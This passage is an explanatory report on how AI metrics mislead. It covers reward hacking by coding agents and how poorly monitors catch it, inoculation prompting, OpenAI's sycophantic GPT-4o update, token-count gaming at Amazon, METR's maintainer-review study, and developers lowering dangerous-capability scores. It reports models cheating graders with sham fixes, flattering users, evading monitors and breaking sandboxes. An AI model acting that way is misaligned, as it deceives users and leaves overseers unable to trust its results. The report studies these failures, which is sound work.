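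Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked, and so did preventing the cheating. But cheating is hard to prevent. The obvious method is to have a second model watch for cheating and to penalise whatever it catches, but the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught only 42 to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. METR warns that such penalties may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, and prefers to use each detected exploit to fix the grader.

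One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model which cheats against instructions learns to associate itself with misbehaviour in general, and that permission breaks this association.

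The researchers chose tasks that were easy to exploit and supplied the methods for exploiting them, so their experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. Inoculation does not solve the original problem, because the developer still has a model that writes sham repairs.

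## User approval and output counts as targets

Developers also pursue targets that need no benchmark, such as the share of answers that users like or the number of code changes an engineer finishes. These numbers come from a product's own records. Both can mislead, even though they can look closer to the goal than a test score, because people sometimes like an answer that is bad for them and engineers can finish changes that no customer needed.

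### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

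OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

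Adding user approval as an extra signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes once approval has more than a third of the weight.

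OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem. It does show that testing changes one at a time can miss harm they cause only in combination.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before release. Its offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, where some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the offline and A/B results more weight than the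 testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also a weak check because the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests track those same ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in a test too, so a good result was poor evidence that the answers were better. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were more independent of the ratings.

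OpenAI monitored the new version for two days after release and decided to intervene. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

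OpenAI judged that the model did worse on the actual goal. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. But OpenAI did not publish how often it gave such answers or any estimate of how many people they harmed, so the size of the damage is unknown.

Later in 2025, a *New York Times* article described chatbot users whose conversations had sent them "spiraling". It prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which describes sycophantic models as exploiting their raters' quirks instead of giving better answers. Individual stories suggest that too much validation can do serious harm, but can't show how often. Ratings from strangers have the same weakness as those from regular users. On Chatbot Arena, visitors had preferred the experimental Llama 4's long answers and emoticons.

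### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is a clearer case because the team knew that the product had got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Two of the executives' main long-term goals were Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like an improvement by their usual metrics.

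People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. The advertisements also became more relevant compared with the bad results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

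A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The testers decide how many users see each version, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session should usually fall as a search engine improves, because people find their answers sooner, but it also falls when they give up. The team therefore wanted fewer queries per session only if people were completing their tasks. It chose sessions per user as the key number to increase, since satisfied users come back more often.

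For example, suppose a typical user has 20 sessions a month with 1.5 queries in each, or 30 queries in all. If a bug cuts this to 19 sessions but raises queries per session to 1.8, total queries rise by 14% to 34.2, although the user is visiting less. Bing's team also wanted to increase revenue only where this did not reduce sessions per user, which made sessions per user a guardrail metric for revenue.

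Search quality got worse in the Bing experiment, but the loss of customers is a prediction. Linden (2012) recalls that such a loss did follow at Amazon, where pop-up advertisements won A/B tests and stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue. This is one insider's recollection, but it covers a longer period than a typical test.

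Kohavi and colleagues repeat a warning from their earlier work against choosing a metric that a team can easily raise by doing something clearly wrong. Any team can check for this before setting a target. For thumbs-up ratings, the wrong change might be to praise every idea a user has.

Bing's solution may not work for chatbots. Someone who returns to a search engine has probably found it useful, but people may return to a chatbot for personal advice because it flatters them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help if people tire of flattery, but not if they come to depend on it.

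### Doubling the number of pull requests

Counts of finished work avoid the problem of flattery but may not show what the work achieves. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a "2×" target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

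The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month before the mandate and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Starting to use AI accounted for about 12%, and the rest came as developers' use of it accumulated.

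That estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Productive developers may also use AI more because they have more to do. With two other methods, the estimated average effect of adoption was only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

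The target also gave engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but he and his colleagues found that pull requests got larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, although a simple response to pressure should have appeared then.

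These checks are good evidence against deliberate gaming, but they can't show that the extra code was useful. AI tools may write longer code than a task needs, which would also make pull requests larger. Some of the extra bug fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, and the researchers had no bug-tracking data to rule this out.

The usual quality measures stayed roughly flat. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, a decline He and colleagues consider slight, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. However, the merge rate had changed in meaning, because a pull request merged in 2026 had often passed an easier or at least a different test. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer dropped from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose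 from about 19% to 84%.

The company therefore reached its target with no sudden drop in quality, but nobody measured whether its customers were better off. The measures could also have missed slow damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. From July 2025 to April 2026, spending per pull request on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold. The company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues advise treating its gains as an upper bound.

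*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and finds less human review where there is more evidence of automation. The review rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI as much as how people treat AI-written code.

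### From code written to software used

A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to track the effect of AI through later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

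| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could report that AI had raised its developers' coding activity by 180%, measured by commits, or the same developers' output by 30%, measured by releases. A target for lines of code would look more impressive than either, but it would be a worse measure of what users received.

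Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. AI produces much more code, but people still have to review it and manage releases. The researchers estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that extra code makes up poorly for a shortage of human effort. If the two count equally, a standard formula for production with this elasticity is

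Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort and Y is the finished output, all starting at 1. Multiplying X by 2.8 while H stays the same raises Y by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

Release counts still don't show whether anyone uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

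By the best available measure, activity rose steeply while the intended outcome stayed flat. But the marketplaces exclude software that companies build for themselves or buy for their staff, such as the kind sold by the company with the "2×" target. More useful software may be reaching those customers without appearing in any app store.

A more direct test compares how long developers take with and without AI. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks the experiment underestimates the benefit of AI because these developers are missing from it.

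### The share of code that AI writes

Google and Anthropic report how much of their code AI writes. A high share shows that their engineers rely on the tools, but it is weak evidence of how much more the engineers achieve.

By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If its developers had still written about 21 a month themselves and AI had only added to that, a 90% share would imply roughly 210 pull requests per developer each month. The actual average was 44, so AI replaced most of the code that developers would otherwise have written. This may have saved them time, but the share doesn't measure how much.

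Independent estimates follow the same pattern. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6%. If people had still written as many functions themselves, AI's share would have increased the total number of functions by about 41%.

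The share of code written by AI also depends on whether a company counts lines, functions or whole pull requests, and whether it includes code that a person later rewrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests, a figure that would exclude AI help that leaves no trace. A share measured in lines is especially easy to raise, because long-winded AI code counts for more than a short human fix.

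Both companies sell AI coding tools, so a high share of AI-written code also advertises their products. Outsiders can reasonably use the share to judge how dependent a company has become on AI, or how much of its code people may not fully understand. Anthropic's separate R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its research its models lead, comes closer to measuring who directs the work. The share of AI-written code doesn't measure whether software is getting better or worse.

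### Rankings by token use

Some employers ranked their staff by how much AI they used, usually measured in tokens, the unit AI companies also use to charge for their models. According to *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening* in The Indian Express, staff at Meta and OpenAI competed on internal leaderboards, a practice workers called "tokenmaxxing", and managers at Meta and Shopify had started to consider AI use in performance reviews.

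A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that the total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. The founder of an AI start-up told the newspaper behind the Indian Express article that a single agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens in a week. By that estimate, anyone at Meta could have matched the average worker's monthly use by leaving one agent running for a week, whether or not it did anything useful. The leaderboard's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had not asked for this.

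The best-documented gaming happened at Amazon. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (May 2026) reported that staff were automating unnecessary tasks with an in-house agent tool to increase their token counts. Amazon had told employees that these counts would not affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg notes that several believed managers were watching the counts anyway. Some employees told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a leaderboard, one of them after managers complained about too little AI use.

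Amazon closed KiroRank, the leaderboard a group of employees had built. Its official announcement said the ranking had achieved its aim of encouraging staff to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, was more candid, saying that the ranking's creators had good intentions but that it had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. A spokesperson quoted in Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* said Amazon had never meant the ranking to promote AI use for its own sake.

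The documented harm at Amazon is wasted money, and the effect on its software is unknown. The press accounts rely largely on anonymous employees, so they can't show how common the cheating was. By July, companies elsewhere were becoming more cautious. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes costs rising without a similar rise in productivity and quotes a consultant whose clients' token bills were doubling almost every other month.

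Encouraging AI use can still make sense. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, criticised the incentives at Amazon but argued that most people won't change how they work without some incentive. The developers in He and colleagues' study also gained more as their total use grew, so an employer may have good reason to push staff to keep using AI through the early months. But an engineer who is learning the tools can have the same token count as one who has left an agent running on a pointless task.

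According to The Decoder, Amazon has replaced token counts with "normalized deployments", a measure meant to capture useful AI-generated code. In new guidance in October, Amazon tells engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Deployments are closer to that goal than tokens are, but like the releases that Demirer and colleagues counted, they happen before anyone knows whether customers benefit. Amazon also wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and a developer can count toward that target by making one trivial request a week.

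## Testing whether a metric predicts real outcomes

A team can check whether a metric, such as deployments or pass rates, predicts what customers get. The team first defines the outcome in observable terms. For the coding assistant, the outcome might be that a project's maintainers accept a repair and nobody reopens the bug within 90 days. The team next measures this outcome independently of the metric, using fresh bugs and reviewers who don't know the scores. (OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was not independent in this sense.) It then compares the outcome with the metric across several versions of the assistant.

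The team then has to repeat the comparison after it has spent some time raising the metric, because the first comparison covered only versions that nobody had yet tuned for the metric. This step is easy to skip, since by then the team already has a good result and another round of expert review costs as much as the last one.

### A correlation that comes from size

In this invented example, the coding team built assistants on four language models of different sizes. It also tuned the large one three times to raise its pass rate. Reviewers checked all seven versions on a fresh sample of real bugs.

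| Assistant | Pass rate on the benchmark | Real bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 14% |
| Medium | 41% | 30% |
| Large | 60% | 43% |
| Very large | 78% | 61% |
| Large, first tuning | 64% | 44% |
| Large, second tuning | 68% | 42% |
| Large, third tuning | 72% | 41% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.997 across the four untuned assistants and 0.93 across all seven, which many people would consider enough to validate the benchmark. But among the four versions of the large model, which the team is choosing between, the correlation is −0.8. Differences of a point or two in real repairs could be noise, so the tuning may have done no harm. Still, it raised the pass rate by twelve points without any visible gain in repairs.

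Differences in model size explain the high correlation, so even an unrelated test, such as solving crosswords, might have ranked the untuned assistants correctly. The team should therefore calculate the correlation among candidates like those it has to choose between, usually versions of the same model.

### Separating abilities from size

Statistical methods can remove some of the effect of model size on scores. Kearns tried this with the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that size alone would predict, so models that were good at one task for their size still tended to be good at others.

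Kearns then assumed that size influences a few hidden abilities, and that these abilities influence the scores:

A = *w* log *n* + ε

B = LA + E

Here *n* is the number of parameters, A is a model's abilities and ε is the part of those abilities that size doesn't explain. B is the model's task scores, L is how much each ability counts in each task, and E is error specific to the task. Before fitting the model, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as size increases.

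A standard analysis without these changes attributed 72% of the tasks' shared variation to a single ability. In Kearns's model, three main abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third in puzzles with several steps to remember.

Kearns credits this result to separating size from ability. However, a version that used the transformed scores but had no term for size found nearly the same three abilities, explaining 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have broken up the single dominant ability. Adding a term for size improved the balance between fit and simplicity, but all three abilities still rose with size.

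Kearns also left out each task in turn and used abilities estimated from the other 18 to predict how the highest-scoring models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant. All the tasks were multiple-choice puzzles from one collection, so the experiment tested only whether scores predict other scores, and didn't measure anything that matters to users.

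### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

A correlation can mislead a team that acts on it even when it has nothing to do with size. Medical researchers learned this from *surrogate outcomes*, measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as death. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats.

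The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. The drugs had improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

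The original correlation was real, but researchers found it by observing patients, not by changing their heartbeats. A badly damaged heart could cause both irregular beats and death, and suppressing the beats would not repair the heart. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms of their own.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter test for surrogates. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Besides being related to the outcome, the surrogate must satisfy

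P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve your prediction of the outcome. The surrogate then captures the treatment's whole effect. Irregular heartbeats fail this test because the drugs suppressed them without reducing deaths.

The coding team can apply the same test, with tuning as the treatment, the pass rate as the surrogate and real repairs as the outcome. Between the large and very large untuned assistants, the share of real bugs fixed rises by one percentage point for each point of pass rate, so an untuned assistant with a pass rate of 72% should fix about 55% of real bugs. The third tuned version has that pass rate but fixes 41%. Tuning therefore changed something that affects repairs but that the pass rate doesn't measure.

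The Prentice criterion is easier to refute than to confirm, because a small study may fail to detect a treatment effect that the surrogate doesn't capture. A surrogate that passes for one treatment may fail for another. Similarly, a benchmark that passed with one training method would need to be checked again if the team adopted a different one.

### Learning from past A/B tests

A company that has run many experiments can look for a proxy that usually moves with the outcome, even if it doesn't capture every effect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method for this at Google. They score a proxy by how closely its measured effect in a new experiment should follow the true effect on the long-term outcome:

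quality = *r* / √(1 + *v*/V).

Here *r* is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome, *V* is how much the true effects on the proxy vary across experiments, and *v* is the variance of the noise in the new experiment.

The better proxy can depend on the size of the experiment. For example, clicks might have an *r* of 0.5 and a *v*/V of 0.56, which gives a quality of 0.4. Return visits might have an *r* of 0.9 but respond so weakly to most changes that *v*/V is 8, which gives a quality of only 0.3. With 16 times as many users, the noise variance falls to a sixteenth, which raises the quality of clicks to 0.49 and that of return visits to 0.73.

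A team can't estimate *r* just by correlating the measured results of its past experiments. The same users supply both measurements, so the sample can, by chance, raise both the proxy and the outcome. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the measured results would have a correlation of about 0.53. Their method estimates the noise within each experiment and removes it.

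They tried it on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, combining three proxies with weights that depended on the size of each test. On held-out tests, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single proxy. By their formula, a quality of 0.302 means that the measured proxy and the true long-term effect point in the same direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% figure covers all experiments, but only about 18% of them gave a statistically significant result on the proxy. Companies normally act on those clearer results, where agreement should be better.

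The method assumes that new experiments resemble the old ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work well where conditions change a lot. Making the proxy a target could cause such a change, because engineers would propose features that raise the proxy in ways that did not occur in the earlier experiments.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

In March 2026 METR compared SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the software projects it draws on. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

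Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get a normalised rate of 34/68, or 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

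The average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score after normalisation, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points below it without normalisation. Together, these gaps imply an average automated score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The averages imply a rejection rate for those patches of about 42% with normalisation and 61% without it.

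The standard error of 2.7 does not include the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on only 47 patches and has a standard error of almost 7 points. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The tests clearly overstate acceptance, but the size of the gap is less certain than METR's standard error implies.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which a user of the software might never notice. They rejected others for breaking different parts of the program or failing to solve the reported problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, and the normalised results were very similar.

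The choice of grader may also affect how models rank. METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests were the grader and 8 minutes when the maintainers were. GPT-5 ranked second under the tests, at 39 minutes, but its horizon under the maintainers was 2 minutes, the same as that of the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These horizons are unstable because few of the benchmark's tasks are long, so the change in order is only suggestive. If it is real, the benchmark could mislead even a developer who uses it only to compare models.

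METR also looked at whether the gap was widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this is weak evidence because the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. So the study doesn't show whether years of competition on the benchmark have weakened its link with acceptance.

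The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now a year old.

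Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has pointed out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. That would reassure a customer who is willing to wait, but developers still have to allow for the gap when they use a score to judge how useful the current model is.

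### Rejected patches and faulty tests

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. The tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faults in more than half of the tasks it examined.

Both findings can be right, because OpenAI examined only tasks that were hard for o3, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. METR's 27 tasks came from a pilot and a later check, and were neither a random sample nor a selection of the hardest. Even in a random sample of 27, one case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

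The two organisations also checked for different things. OpenAI asked whether a task was faulty, for example because its tests could reject a valid solution, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected a valid patch. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, and the patch also fails to fix the bug, OpenAI would count a faulty task and METR would count a correct rejection. As models improve, a larger share of their failing patches will be valid ones that faulty tests reject, so METR's assumption becomes less safe.

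### Whether AI makes developers faster

Besides acceptable patches, an employer wants its developers to get more useful work done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of how AI affects developer speed. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

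Because the developers defined each task before the toss, AI could not improve the result by splitting work into more pieces or producing longer code, as it can with counts of pull requests. The researchers compared average completion times using

S = (time with AI allowed / time without AI) − 1.

A negative S means that AI saved time. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted time savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

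The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, according to METR, so a model could score respectably on the benchmark and still slow developers down. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large and had strict standards, and the developers knew them well, but fewer than half had used the main AI tool before.

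METR's follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut completion time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's completion time.

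Selection made even these estimates hard to trust. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest time savings from the estimates. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless says that newer models appear to speed developers up materially.

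Surveys are cheaper to run than trials. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave answers with medians ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can overstate the benefit because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart that adds little to a project.

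These are still beliefs, and the first trial showed how wrong they can be. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

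### Tests closer to paid work

Researchers can also narrow the gap between metric and outcome by building the benchmark from work that people have paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, video production and game development. Each project includes the original instructions, the files needed for the job and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

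Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead.

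The best agent at the launch in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. That result is now a year old and is a poor guide to today's agents. Scores so close to zero made it hard to tell the agents apart. Evaluators therefore also compared the agents' work in pairs and found that newer models were improving.

Agents looked much stronger on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI researchers led by Tejal Patwardhan published that autumn. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as close to human level on particular kinds of task common to many professions, such as writing and web research. The two results are compatible because an agent can handle many of the tasks in a job and still fail to deliver a complete project. A firm that wants to hand over whole projects would therefore learn more from the Remote Labor Index than from GDPval, which is more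 informative for a firm that wants to help its staff with separate tasks.

The index is still a proxy for paid work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, and its evaluators are not the paying clients. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost all the work is unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The index also counts every professional's work as a success by definition, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they saw.

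## Metrics that trigger safety measures

Developers usually benefit from high scores. But a law or a company's own policy may require safety measures when a model reaches a measured level of capability, such as tighter security for any model that can help with cyberattacks. The developer then has a reason to want a low score on the dangerous capability and a high score on any safety test.

Suppose the coding team's company has promised to restrict access to any assistant that can break into at least half of 100 test programs. The current version would average 52% over many such tests, but it will score below 50% on a single test about 31% of the time. If the company runs three tests on separate sets of programs and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to 67%. The company could also lower the score by giving the assistant poor tools or too little time. OpenAI tripled a model's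 score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the harness, and such settings can lower a score just as easily. Even an honest team may underestimate the assistant's ability if it checks the test for faults only after an alarming result.

Some dangerous capabilities also attract customers, which gives developers an opposing incentive. Anthropic promotes Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as its most capable model for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. This skill is useful to both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic offers the general public the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with filters that block high-risk requests.

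### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

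A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and a model can't lower it by behaving differently in a test.

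Training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because it had concentrated on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Both models very probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption still applies to GPT-5. But a threshold set between the two models' compute levels would have applied to GPT-4.5 and not to the more capable GPT-5.

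The comparison also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to that run are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development (R&D) compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so developers can't stay under the threshold by shifting compute to those steps. It leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, although GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose from 35% to 63% through increased reasoning effort alone.

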